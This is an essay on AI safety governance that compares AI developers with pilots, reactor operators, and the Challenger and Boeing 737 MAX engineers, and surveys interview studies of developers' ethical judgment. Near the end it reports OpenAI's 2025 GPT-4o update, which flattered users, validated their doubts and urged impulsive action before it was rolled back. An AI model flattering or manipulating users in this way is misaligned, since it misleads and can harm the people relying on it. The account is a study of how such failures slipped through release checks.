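Registering auditors will not make them independent, because the company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor and decides how much she sees. The accountants who approved Enron's books were licensed. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a board to inspect auditors' work and barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, rather than requiring a harder licensing examination.

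## Evidence from aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight

Airline pilots and nuclear reactor operators have licences, as Enron's accountants did, but they also work from detailed procedures, practise emergencies in simulators, and have colleagues whose job includes catching their mistakes. Flying and nuclear power are much safer than they were in the 1970s. It is hard to tell how much of this comes from trained judgment, because aircraft and reactors improved as well. Accident investigations provide some evidence because they reconstruct what people knew and did, sometimes second by second. But investigators know the outcome, and they seldom study the many occasions when the same behaviour did no harm.

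### Speaking up in the cockpit

In December 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. Ten people died. The other two cockpit crew members knew that fuel was low and mentioned it, but not forcefully enough to make him land. The following year, after a series of accidents blamed partly on authoritarian captains, NASA held a workshop on teamwork in the cockpit. *Whither CRM?* (Pollitt, Vlaskamp et al., 2026) traces crew resource management (CRM) to that workshop. CRM is now compulsory training for airline crews.

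Crew resource management (CRM) teaches pilots to speak up, check each other and share the work. Many courses teach first officers to object in steps. They ask a question, then name the danger, then propose a specific action, and take the controls if the captain still does nothing. When something breaks, one pilot flies the aircraft while the other works on the fault, so that the fault doesn't distract them both. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Crew Resource Management Training* (2004) replaced the term "pilot not flying" with "pilot monitoring" because watching the other pilot is a job in itself.

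The FAA advises airlines to promise in their manuals that pilots will not suffer for appropriately questioning a colleague. It also considers crew resource management (CRM) most effective in a training programme built around clear standard procedures. One likely reason is that a first officer finds it easier to tell a captain that he is below the minimum altitude than that he is being unwise.

A pilot may fly for thirty years without losing both engines, so pilots learn to handle such emergencies in simulators rather than through ordinary flying. In line-oriented flight training, a full crew flies a realistic trip in their usual roles, and something goes wrong on the way. The instructor normally doesn't intervene, so the crew deals with the consequences of its decisions until the end. The crew then discusses a recording of the session. The FAA suggests erasing the recording afterwards so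 that people speak freely.

Simulators offer the practice and quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought intuition needs, even for events that almost never occur. This works because engineers know fairly well how a damaged aircraft behaves. Nobody knows how a catastrophic AI release would unfold, so an exercise simulating one would partly teach staff the designer's guesses. It could still teach a release committee how to disagree. Pollitt and colleagues cite research in which cheap, unrealistic simulations taught coordination as well as expensive ones. They also warn that predictable scenarios tend to teach crews to follow the procedure, while varied ones prepare them better for surprises.

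### A checklist that did not fit

American regulations require airlines to give crews a check procedure that does not depend on memory, and require crews to follow it. Degani and Wiener (1990), in *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, distinguish the normal checklist, which crews use on every flight, from the abnormal checklist, which they use in emergencies. The normal checklist covers items such as the flap setting before takeoff, and lets each pilot check the other. The abnormal checklist gives the steps for handling a fault the crew may never have met. The pilots must still decide whether the list fits the fault, who should work through it and where to land.

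People easily skip items on a familiar checklist. Degani and Wiener describe three American crashes within 15 months in which investigators blamed misuse of a checklist. In two of them, the crew took off without extending the flaps. For *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, Dismukes and Berman (2010) had observers sit in on 60 flights at three airlines. According to NASA's *Flight Path Monitoring*, the observers found between 1 and 19 deviations from checklist and monitoring procedures on every flight. These were ordinary flights, so the crews kept getting evidence that skipping an item does no harm.

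The opposite problem arose in January 2009, when US Airways flight 1549 hit geese after leaving New York and lost thrust in both engines. The FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* describes how the captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, before taking over the controls. He told the first officer to work through the checklist for losing both engines. Airbus had designed that checklist for a failure at high altitude, where the crew would have far more time. Flight 1549 never got much above 3,000 feet and was in the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after hitting the birds.

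The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to relight the engines, roughly a sixth of the time they had. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American crashes, concluded that the damage made relighting impossible and that the crew could not have known this. The crew never finished the checklist, but starting the auxiliary power unit early kept the electrical systems running, which improved the landing on the water. All 155 people on board survived. The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* credits the crew's decisions and teamwork, and some luck, since the aircraft happened to carry equipment for long flights over water.

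The captain saved the flight without abandoning written procedures. His first officer was using the emergency checklist, as company procedure required, and the NTSB found that the pilots would have been more likely to complete one written for low altitude. Its *Aircraft Accident Report* recommended creating such a checklist and including "opt outs or gates" in emergency checklists, so that a crew can leave a list that does not fit. A release checklist for AI models could include a similar early step, where staff consider what is different about the model and whether the remaining items still make sense. Staff should be able to use this step to add tests, but not to skip a failed one.

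### What reviews of crew training found

Pilots like crew resource management (CRM) training, and it changes what they say and do in tests. *Team training in the skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues) reviewed 58 accounts of the training and found better learning and some of the desired changes in behaviour. *Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues), a later meta-analysis of 16 studies, found large effects on attitudes and behaviour. But the FAA says that attitudes slip back without regular refreshers.

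The evidence on accidents is much weaker. *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006) covered 28 further evaluations in aviation, medicine, shipping and other industries. Results for learning and behaviour were mixed, and the reviewers could not establish whether the training had made anyone safer. *Evaluating Crew Resource Management (CRM) and Single-Pilot Resource Management (SRM) in Aviation* (Idowu, Augustine and colleagues, 2024) is more favourable, concluding that CRM reduced errors and improved safety, while SRM, the version for pilots who fly alone, was less effective. But airlines differ from private flying in many ways besides training, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of training.

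In one of the larger tests, *An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme* (O'Connor, Jones and colleagues, 2012) examined 51,570 survey responses from US Navy aviators, of which 83% agreed that the training was helping performance and safety. This is less impressive given that 85% of answers across the whole survey were equally positive. The aviators also tended to believe that they performed as well in an emergency as on a normal flight, though they did not believe this of other people.

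O'Connor and colleagues then looked at 238 serious accidents between 1997 and 2007. Poor crew coordination played a part in 69% of them, and the accident rate did not change significantly over the period. The flat rate is weak evidence about whether the training worked, because the Navy had introduced CRM in the late 1980s and everybody in the study had received it. If the training had prevented a third of accidents throughout, the rate would still have stayed flat.

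Even a proper comparison would have needed many years of data. The Navy had about 22 of these accidents a year. If a new course cut that by a fifth, to about 17, the drop would be only slightly larger than the random year-to-year variation. The Navy would therefore need about 16 years of records before the course and 16 years after it for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. An AI company that hopes to prevent disasters through training will never be able to prove that the training works by counting disasters.

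Pollitt and colleagues, some of whom are airline captains, think many courses have become a "checkbox" exercise of recycled slides and online modules. They cite evidence that many first officers still hesitate to speak up. Decades of training have evidently not removed the fear of contradicting a captain, even though captains and first officers share the risk of a crash.

### Reactor operators and their peers

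The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each reactor operator individually. Candidates must pass a written examination and an operating test, part of which takes place in a control room simulator. The licence lasts six years and covers only the plant the operator trained for. Employers must keep retraining their operators and give them an operating test every year and a written examination every two years. An operator who works too few shifts in a quarter must requalify under supervision before running the reactor again.

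Nuclear regulations allow staff to depart from a plant's licence conditions in an emergency if the public needs immediate protection and staff can see no permitted action that would protect them as well. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure first. Pilots may also break any flight rule as far as an emergency requires. Both waivers exist to protect people from immediate danger, and neither allows anyone to break a rule because a schedule is slipping.

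The operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania also had licences. They had all the authority they needed, but their training and rules both failed. In March 1979, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A misleading water-level reading convinced the operators that the system was too full, which they had been trained to fear, so they wrongly cut back the emergency water supply. Part of the core melted. The presidential commission under John Kemeny blamed poor training, confusing procedures and badly designed controls. It also found that operators in Ohio had met a similar fault 18 months earlier, but nobody had passed on the lesson.

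Later that year the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years, watch people work and grade the plant from 1 to 5. INPO does not publish the grades. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the sociologist Joseph Rees explained that chief executives took the reviews seriously because, after Three Mile Island, they believed one more accident at any plant could end the whole industry. INPO also showed the executives one another's grades at an annual meeting, so the head of a badly run plant had to face peers whose businesses he had put at risk.

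Plant owners also faced pressure from their insurer and the regulator. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little result, before the NRC shut it in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner's board a harsh assessment of its management, and the company's top executives soon left.

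Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per American reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. The NRC tightened its requirements over the same period, so nobody can say how much of the decline peer review caused. NRC inspectors and peer reviewers also both missed a serious danger at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten through the reactor vessel's lid almost to its thin inner lining.

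AI companies also have reason to fear one another's accidents, since a catastrophe at one could bring harsh regulation on all. But American utilities in the 1980s mostly had local monopolies and lost nothing by helping each other. When a presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill proposed a similar institute for oil companies in 2011, it noted that they compete directly and guard their technology. This is at least as true of AI developers, where a visiting team from a rival would see commercially valuable secrets. AI developers also have no mutual insurer to raise the premium of a company that does badly in a review.

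### The management hat

The evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, unanimously recommended waiting. The rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints became less resilient in the cold, and the forecast was near freezing. NASA managers were "appalled" by the evidence behind the recommendation but would not launch without Thiokol's approval. Robert Lund, the company's vice-president for engineering, repeated his objections until his boss, Jerald Mason, told him, "Take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat." Lund changed his mind, and the next morning an O-ring failed and seven astronauts died. The philosopher Michael Davis tells this story in a passage reprinted in Cleveland State University's *Ethics & Professional Responsibility*.

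The textbook treats this as a failure of professional judgment, because Lund let the company's needs replace his duty to the public. That is a fair criticism of Lund, but other engineers did not give way. Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson kept arguing until it was clear that nobody was listening, and Mason then polled only the managers. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, so another vice-president signed it in Utah. Strümke and colleagues wanted licences for AI developers to solve this problem of managers overriding engineers who object.

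Better training in statistics might have helped. The engineers showed NASA damage from a flight at 53°F, but NASA knew of damage at 75°F too, so the connection with cold looked weak. The presidential commission under William Rogers later included the flights without damage. All four launches at 63°F or below had damaged O-rings, compared with 3 of 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be about 0.3%:

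(7/24) × (6/23) × (5/22) × (4/21) ≈ 0.003

The commission chose its dividing line after the accident, which makes the figure look somewhat stronger than it is. Still, the relevant data existed that evening, but nobody put them on one chart. The racing-team case used in the debiasing study was modelled on this omission.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the error began years before the launch. When engineers first found damaged O-rings, they analysed the damage, decided that it was tolerable, and flew again. Each safe return made that level of damage seem normal, so somewhat worse damage on the next flight seemed like a small step. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the managers followed NASA's procedures and did not knowingly gamble with lives, but the culture they worked in had gradually changed what they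 considered acceptable.

Critics thought Vaughan's account let powerful people off too lightly. Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial accidents, argued that she had used culture to explain what was really an exercise of power, since managers with a schedule to keep had overruled engineers who saw the danger. McDonald's evidence also suggests that the managers followed procedure less faithfully than Vaughan's account implies. He had pointed out that evening that Thiokol had qualified the boosters only down to 40°F. A NASA manager answered that the limit applied to the propellant, which cools slowly, not to the joints.

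The two explanations fit different parts of the story. Normalisation explains why the shuttle was still flying with a seal that everyone knew was faulty, but not why a unanimous recommendation was reversed within a few hours. By then Lund had the formal authority to stop the launch, but he lacked independence. His boss was beside him, and on the phone was a major customer whose contract had earned Thiokol $150 million. The burden of proof had also shifted. A contractor normally had to show that it was safe to fly, but the engineers felt that they now had to prove it was unsafe, and their data were too patchy for that. OpenAI took the stricter approach in its decision about Astra.

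### Boeing's engineers and the regulator

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's staff to approve work on its behalf. These employees used to report directly to the FAA. Under an arrangement Boeing adopted in 2009, the company chose them and they reported to its managers.

Some of them worked on the 737 MAX, which had new software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but the software used only one at a time. Faulty readings led to crashes in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019 that killed 346 people.

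A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that one of the authorised engineers had asked in 2015 whether a single sensor failure could mislead the software, but Boeing kept the design. Boeing's safety analysis also assumed that pilots would react within four seconds if the software activated wrongly, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. At least four authorised engineers knew about the simulator result, and none told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised staff who answered said they had perceived undue pressure.

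The pressure came from Boeing's sales pitch for the MAX, which was that existing 737 pilots could fly it without simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if its pilots did need that training. It also persuaded the FAA to let it leave the software out of the pilots' manual, so the crew in Indonesia faced an emergency nobody had warned them about. The Ethiopian pilots knew about the software and carried out part of the emergency checklist, but by then they were flying too fast to turn the trim wheel by hand. They crashed after switching the electric trim system back on.

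Pilot training and the rules both failed, largely because the people who could correct them worked for a company that would pay for the correction. Unlike Lund, the authorised engineers acted for a regulator and could have told it what they knew, but their managers still controlled their pay and careers. Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve each person who acts for it and by banning interference with their work. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing had improved its arrangements, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and layoffs. An evaluator at an AI company is usually in a weaker position than these engineers because she has no regulator to act for.

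### Five features compared

The table compares the people in these cases with frontier AI developers on five features that could help judgment develop and prevail.

| | Airline pilots | Reactor operators | Thiokol engineers, 1986 | Boeing's authorised engineers | AI developers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated practice | Yes | Yes | Partly; no launch had been so cold | Partly; new models are rare | Testing yes, catastrophes no |
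| Fast feedback | Yes | Yes, mainly in simulators | After each flight | Slow | Testing often, catastrophes no |
| Agreed standard | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Mostly | No |
| Authority to stop | Yes | Yes | Lund only | On paper | Mainly senior executives |
| Independence from the employer | Partly | Partly | No | Little | Little |

People remember these cases because of how they ended, so we cannot prove from the table which feature matters most. Independence also matters less for pilots than for the others, because a pilot who gives in to pressure is on board and shares the risk, whereas Lund was in Utah and in no physical danger.

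In 2026, AI developers get repeated practice and fairly fast feedback in routine testing but not in decisions about potentially catastrophic releases, and they have no simulator realistic enough to make up for this. Companies could do more on their own by having staff rehearse a disputed release in which the chief executive plays his or her own role.

AI developers have no agreed standard for how much risk is too much. They could write one together, as the nuclear industry did, but the utilities agreed to do so only after a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down.

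Senior leaders hold most of the authority to stop work. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, no published framework gives an ordinary evaluator authority comparable to a first officer's authority to take the controls from the captain. The evaluator can report a breach of policy, but that helps only if the policy clearly forbids what her managers want to do.

Independence is the hardest feature for a company to provide on its own. Most of the people who test a model and approve its release depend on its developer for their salary, and often for shares that may gain value from a successful launch. A company can and should promise not to punish people who object, as airlines do, but Boeing's experience suggests that they will still take into account who decides their pay.

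## Interviews with and surveys of AI developers

Boeing surveyed its authorised engineers to find out how much pressure they felt. No frontier AI developer appears to have published a similar survey, and there seems to be no public survey of whether frontier staff would speak up about an unsafe release. Researchers have instead interviewed people who build AI and other software at more ordinary companies, mostly in 2022 or earlier. Frontier staff have also written a few public letters. The interviews describe real decisions, which most of the experiments could not. But they rely on self-reports, and someone who says she would halt a harmful project may not do it.

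### Where forty developers went for help

Griffin, Green and Welie (2024), in *The ethical wisdom of AI developers*, studied how much practical wisdom developers have and what hinders it. They recruited 40 developers from around the world on LinkedIn and interviewed them between February and October 2022, finishing the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They usually held the interviews outside working hours so that employers would not find out. Only seven of the developers worked in the technology industry, and the others worked in healthcare, finance, universities and elsewhere.

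Most of these developers noticed ethical questions. Thirty-two could describe at least one debate in their field in some detail, usually about biased data, and three knew of none. Of the 37 who answered the question, 27 said they had been unsure at some point in the previous five years about the ethical thing to do with a dataset or model. The researchers asked those 27 where they had gone for help and asked the others where they would go. Most people gave more than one answer.

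| Source of help | Developers who named it |
|---|---|
| Colleagues or team members | 15 |
| A manager | 11 |
| Nowhere to go | 9 |
| Friends and family | 5 |
| Ethics experts inside or outside the company | 4 |
| Mentors | 3 |
| Social media | 3 |
| The community the system affects | 1 |
| A code of ethics | 0 |

People who volunteer to talk about ethics are probably more likely than most to know a code, so the count of zero is unlikely to be due to who was sampled. It also fits the ACM experiment, where most professionals had not known of the code. Staff at frontier AI developers may differ, because a safety framework determines what they must do before a launch and they have to read at least parts of it.

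Colleagues are a reasonable choice if they know more than the person asking, but Griffin et al. think they rarely do. Eleven of the developers had received no ethics training. Workplace training, which 16 had received, covered only research integrity, data security and privacy. Only one developer had taken a full university course on ethics. Colleagues also tend to share a deadline and a background, and Cowgill's experiment with machine-learning engineers suggests that similar people make similar mistakes.

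All 38 developers who were asked thought they should have some ethics training, but many disliked the idea of a course. One recalled that classmates would have "blown off" an ethics class. The developers wanted to discuss ethics during their ordinary work, preferably with an expert in the room, which is closer to Harvard's embedded sessions than to separate seminars. The format they prefer may not teach them the most, since separate seminars did best in one meta-analysis.

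### Ethical choices that look technical

In the same interviews, 17 developers said they could pause a project or withdraw part of a system while someone investigated a possible harm. Another 13 said they could only take the matter to a manager, and 7 said they could not intervene. Seven developers mentioned cases in which someone had stopped a project for ethical reasons, and one research scientist said that people who did so almost always received praise.

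This is more authority than any frontier company's published framework gives an ordinary evaluator. However, nobody checked whether the 17 had ever used it, and pausing a shop's recommendation system costs much less than delaying a frontier model. Developers also said they had much less power to intervene once a system was in use, which is when the harm is usually easier to see.

When the researchers asked developers what people in their role should be able to do, 16 said they should be able to stop a project themselves, while 18 preferred to refer the decision to someone else. Some thought junior developers should raise concerns and senior developers should act on them.

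Developers often made ethical choices without recognising them as such. One data scientist described balancing a measure of safety against a measure of fairness, which may feel like tuning a model to the person doing it. *This is Just a Prototype*, a study of startup-like software projects, found that developers felt most responsible for things like fixing bugs and meeting project goals. They had ethical concerns too, but these didn't affect how they worked. *Algorithmic Accountability as a Virtue or a Mechanism?* (2025), based on interviews with 17 AI developers, found that those who judge actions by their consequences typically saw accountability as a form of quality assurance.

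An engineer at a frontier company makes the same kind of choice when she sets the score at which a classifier blocks a question about viruses. A lower cut-off stops more would-be attackers but also blocks more biology students. If she thinks of the cut-off as a technical setting, she may choose whatever value performs best on a benchmark, and the release committee may never learn that anyone made a choice. Ethics courses could help, since they are fairly good at teaching people to notice such choices.

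Griffin and colleagues did not ask what stood in the way of better judgment, but developers kept bringing it up. They most often mentioned incentives that reward profit and reputation. They also mentioned the rush to market. Another barrier was a narrow view of the work, since it's hard to think about ethics after six hours of trying to get a software package to run. Some developers had coworkers who believed so firmly in the benefits of AI that they thought any delay would lead to deaths.

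One data scientist described displacement well, saying that people at work had no time for ethics and asked only whether they were complying with the relevant law. Once the answer was yes, the data scientist said, "it's a mad race". A research scientist at a company with its own ethics specialists said that staff could challenge the specialists' guidance, but that anyone in a hurry would simply follow it. In both accounts, people follow the rule instead of using their own judgment mainly because they are short of time. A company that wanted its staff to think beyond the rule would therefore have to give them time as well as encouragement.

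### Four excuses

In *Excuses, excuses* (2025), Griffin, Green and Welie examined how developers justify themselves, using other researchers' interviews as well as their own. They began with the problem of many hands, a term from the political theorist Dennis Thompson. When hundreds of people each build a small part of a system, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for what the whole system does.

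Devdiscourse's *‘Problem of many hands’ shields AI developers from blame* (2025) lists the four excuses they found, along with their replies:

- Intention: developers say they are responsible only for the use they intended. But someone who can foresee a misuse should at least take precautions against it.
- Ignorance: developers say they cannot predict what others will do with a system. But the people who select and prepare the data are in the best position to guess.
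- Compulsion: developers say the employer made them do it. The pressure is real, but they often still choose the settings and thresholds.
- Inevitability: developers say the harm will come with progress whatever they do. If so, that is a reason to start reducing it.

Evaluators at frontier companies can hardly use the first two excuses, because looking for misuse is their job. Inevitability is a much better argument for them than for the maker of a hiring tool, because holding back a model may achieve little if a competitor is about to release an equally dangerous one. Anthropic's marginal risk analysis is a formal version of this argument. The argument is sometimes correct, but it is always convenient for the company, so requiring extra approval when a report relies heavily on the analysis seems sensible.

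Some developers respond to compulsion by resisting quietly. In Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, an interview about her doctoral thesis, Griffin says that developers can quit, blow the whistle and badly damage their careers, or resort to "malicious compliance". Those who choose malicious compliance do the work badly or claim that an unethical request is technically impossible. This may be understandable when someone is building an intrusive advertising tool, but it would be dangerous on a safety team, because a release committee depends on engineers to report truthfully what works. An evaluator who invents a fault to delay a launch also makes the committee less likely to believe reports of real faults.

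### What happens when an engineer objects

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, started with people who already had an objection. In 2022 they surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 of them, asking whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on. The most common concerns were about military uses, privacy, advertising and surveillance. Few if any of the engineers were discussing systems like frontier models, but the researchers' method of sorting concerns by scope also works well for those models. The last column below gives invented frontier-model equivalents.

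| Scope of the concern | What an engineer reported | Equivalent at a frontier AI company |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | An error in simulations used for crane safety | A dangerous-capability test that crashed halfway |
| A feature | Tracking workers through an app on their own phones | A setting that lets large customers turn off a safeguard |
| A product | A model to find people likely to take on unsustainable debt | A release with weak safeguards |
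| The company's purpose | Payday lending | Building more capable models at all |

Concerns were harder to resolve when they questioned goals the organisation was firmly committed to. The engineer at the payday lender saw no point in objecting, because "you're actually asking to shut down the business". The crane error led to a big investigation, partly because several recent, well-publicised crane accidents had made everyone nervous.

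A frontier company could therefore have a good record of listening to its staff and still ignore the objections that matter most. Most of the reported problems it fixes will be bugs, so it would learn more from a separate count of the objections that would have delayed a launch than from the total number of fixes.

The engineers responded to their concerns in many ways, from proposing a technical fix to resigning in protest, and Widder and colleagues describe a psychological toll. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not get their concerns resolved. Financial need, insecure immigration status, workplace culture and company incentives held some engineers back. The respondents had been programming for 17 years on average, so inexperience doesn't explain why they struggled to get concerns resolved.

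People with concerns chose to answer the survey, so it cannot show how common such concerns are. In a separate 2024 survey by researchers in Oslo, over half of 421 software developers had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). The result does not show whether they objected at the time or only saw the problem later.

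### People whose job is to object

Some technology companies employ staff specifically to raise ethical concerns. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on such teams. The interviewees' coworkers were usually friendly and said they would be happy to help, but little happened without support from senior leaders.

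These companies prioritised product launches, so they were unlikely to act on a recommendation that might delay one. They also rewarded measurable results, and a harm that did not occur is difficult to measure. Frequent reorganisations separated ethics staff from the people whose trust they had earned. With little formal backing, ethics staff had to rely on persuasion and took considerable personal risks, particularly if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

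The sample may make conditions look better than they were. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Four who did talk refused to be recorded. But people with a grievance may have been keener to talk.

Safety staff at frontier companies have some advantages over these ethics teams. Their tests produce numbers, and a safety framework can require those results before a launch. But safety teams are still vulnerable to reorganisation. OpenAI created a team in July 2023 to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people and dissolved it in May 2024.

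Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, reached similar conclusions from 26 interviews. Practitioners most often described a lack of accountability and decision-makers who reacted only to outside pressure. One recommendation from a workshop where the researchers presented early findings was to give people at every level of a company a veto. The nurses in Michigan had a similar power, but only over steps that everyone accepted. An evaluator would often be vetoing a disputed judgment, so she would need more skill than the nurses or a narrower veto.

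Rakova and colleagues also describe research by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan on corporate privacy, which complicates the case for precise rules. Where privacy law was ambiguous, companies relied more on the judgment of their own privacy professionals, which gave those professionals more autonomy and power. A detailed list of requirements might have reduced their job to checking that colleagues had followed it. Vague wording in safety frameworks could strengthen safety staff in the same way. But privacy professionals could point to a regulator who might punish the company for misreading the law, and a vague safety framework creates no such fear if the company itself decides what it means.

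The most optimistic interview findings come from Britain. *Tech Ethics, Organizational Values, and Ethical Work* (Maile, Brooks and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews in 2021 and 2022 with 30 employees of five technology businesses, including an internet provider and a small recruitment startup. The researchers concluded that a company's values can encourage moral conduct when people practise and believe in them. They criticise Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy for setting out safety standards with hardly any discussion of values.

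That criticism is partly fair, because a policy cannot foresee every case and staff need some idea of its purpose. But the researchers approached the five companies through senior directors or human resources departments, and companies with unhappy staff had good reason to refuse. The study also did not compare companies with strong and weak values, or check employees' accounts against what they did. Values can also lead staff to support a launch, because people who sincerely believe that their company is the safest one in the race may feel a duty to keep it in front.

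### Letters from frontier staff

Public criticism of an employer is better evidence of what an employee believes than an anonymous interview, because the employee risks something by speaking. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The month before, the journalist Kelsey Piper had reported in Vox that departing OpenAI staff could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the letter, had refused, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI abandoned the practice after the report.

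The signatories asked companies to stop using such agreements, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against anyone who goes public after other channels have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they mostly cover illegal acts, and many AI risks were not yet illegal. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI remained anonymous.

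California's SB 53 later met some of these demands. Since January 2026, frontier developers may not punish employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report it to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a suitable person inside the company, and they are protected even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who has used it.

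SB 53's protection has gaps. An engineer outside the safety team who discovers a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers breaches of the law. SB 53 does not specifically protect someone who goes to the press, and it suits clear dangers better than disputed ones. An evaluator who found that managers had hidden a test result would have a strong case. If she thought a safeguard was 70% likely to hold and her manager thought 95%, she might struggle to show a specific and substantial danger. Even when she can report a decision, the law gives her no power to delay it.

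In July 2026, staff at AI firms published another letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,100 employees had signed at launch. A company can sideline one critic fairly easily but would struggle to sideline hundreds, so signing took less courage than in 2024. The larger number of signatures is also much better evidence that many people in the industry share a concern. The count includes employees in any role, from sales to evaluation, so it's less clear how many signatories make safety decisions.

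A professional norm sets out what members of a profession must do themselves, and members think less of colleagues who break it. These letters could be seen as the start of such norms, because staff from competing companies agreed on something in public without a licensing board or a common degree. But all four requests in the 2024 letter concerned how companies should treat their staff. None of the signatories promised, for instance, to refuse to approve a risk report that omitted a bad result. Such a rule would be easy to write and most evaluators would probably accept it, so it would be a good first rule for a profession.

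### Lack of skill or lack of power

Researchers disagree about what developers need to act ethically. Griffin and colleagues conclude that developers are willing and permitted to do so but lack the skill. Pope Leo XIV similarly urged builders of AI to "cultivate moral discernment", and the essayist Dominic Burbidge has argued that AI ethics must begin with the people who write the code. The New Atlantis published a reply to Burbidge titled *Making Coders Moral Is Not a Good Enough Answer to AI Ethics*. Widder and colleagues want ethics programmes to spend less effort teaching engineers to spot problems and more helping them gain the collective power to fix them. In *Power, Ethics, and Resistance in Tech Work*, Payberah likewise calls technology ethics a political and collective practice.

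Part of the disagreement comes from the questions the researchers asked. Griffin asked developers about times when they were unsure what was right, and most described dilemmas. Only four described knowing what was right but being unable to do it. Widder asked about ethical concerns, and people who have a concern usually have some idea of what is right already, so the engineers talked about what had stopped them. Griffin's team also inferred that developers lacked skill from how little training and guidance they had, without testing it. The barrier their developers mentioned most was bad incentives, which supports Widder's view at least as well as Griffin's.

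Events at OpenAI in November 2023 suggest that employee power alone would not be enough. After the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The staff evidently had enormous power when they agreed, and they used it to overrule the body that was supposed to put the company's mission ahead of its profits. They may have been right, since the board explained itself badly, but many of them also owned shares whose value depended on the outcome.

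A defender of Widder's view could answer that staff usually win when they want what investors want. That is mostly true, but in 2018 Google decided not to renew Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, after thousands of its employees protested. The contract was small by Google's standards, and a frontier model is worth far more to the company that built it than Maven was to Google.

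Developers at frontier companies probably lack skill in some decisions and power in others. An evaluator who cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test needs skill, and a veto would not help her. If she knows the test was weak but her manager leaves that out of the summary, she needs power. Teaching people to notice more problems without letting them act on any could even do harm. Of the four developers in Griffin's interviews who knew what was right but could not do it, three left their team or company, so their employers made later decisions without them.

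## Safety decisions at AI companies in 2025 and 2026

AI companies have published accounts of several safety decisions they made in 2025 and 2026, usually because something had gone wrong. Such an account can explain one bad outcome but can't show how common such outcomes are. Readers can compare the accounts more easily by asking what the written rule required, who used judgment, whether they added a stop or waived one, and what the company changed afterwards.

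### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The new version was sycophantic, flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that staff recognised the problem by Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

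No written rule required OpenAI to stop this release. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, while tests for problems such as deception mainly tracked progress. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI published nine days before the release, dealt with severe harms such as biological attacks and left persuasion to other policies. One of those policies, the Model Spec, describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. It discouraged sycophancy, but no test before release measured it.

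OpenAI also had experienced model designers talk to each new version before launch, which staff called "vibe checks". Some of them felt that this version was slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly mention sycophancy. The update did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI launched it and a week later described the launch as "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was overruling the testers on the basis of the numbers.

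The decision-makers chose not to add a stop in response to the testers' doubts, though they did not waive any alarm.

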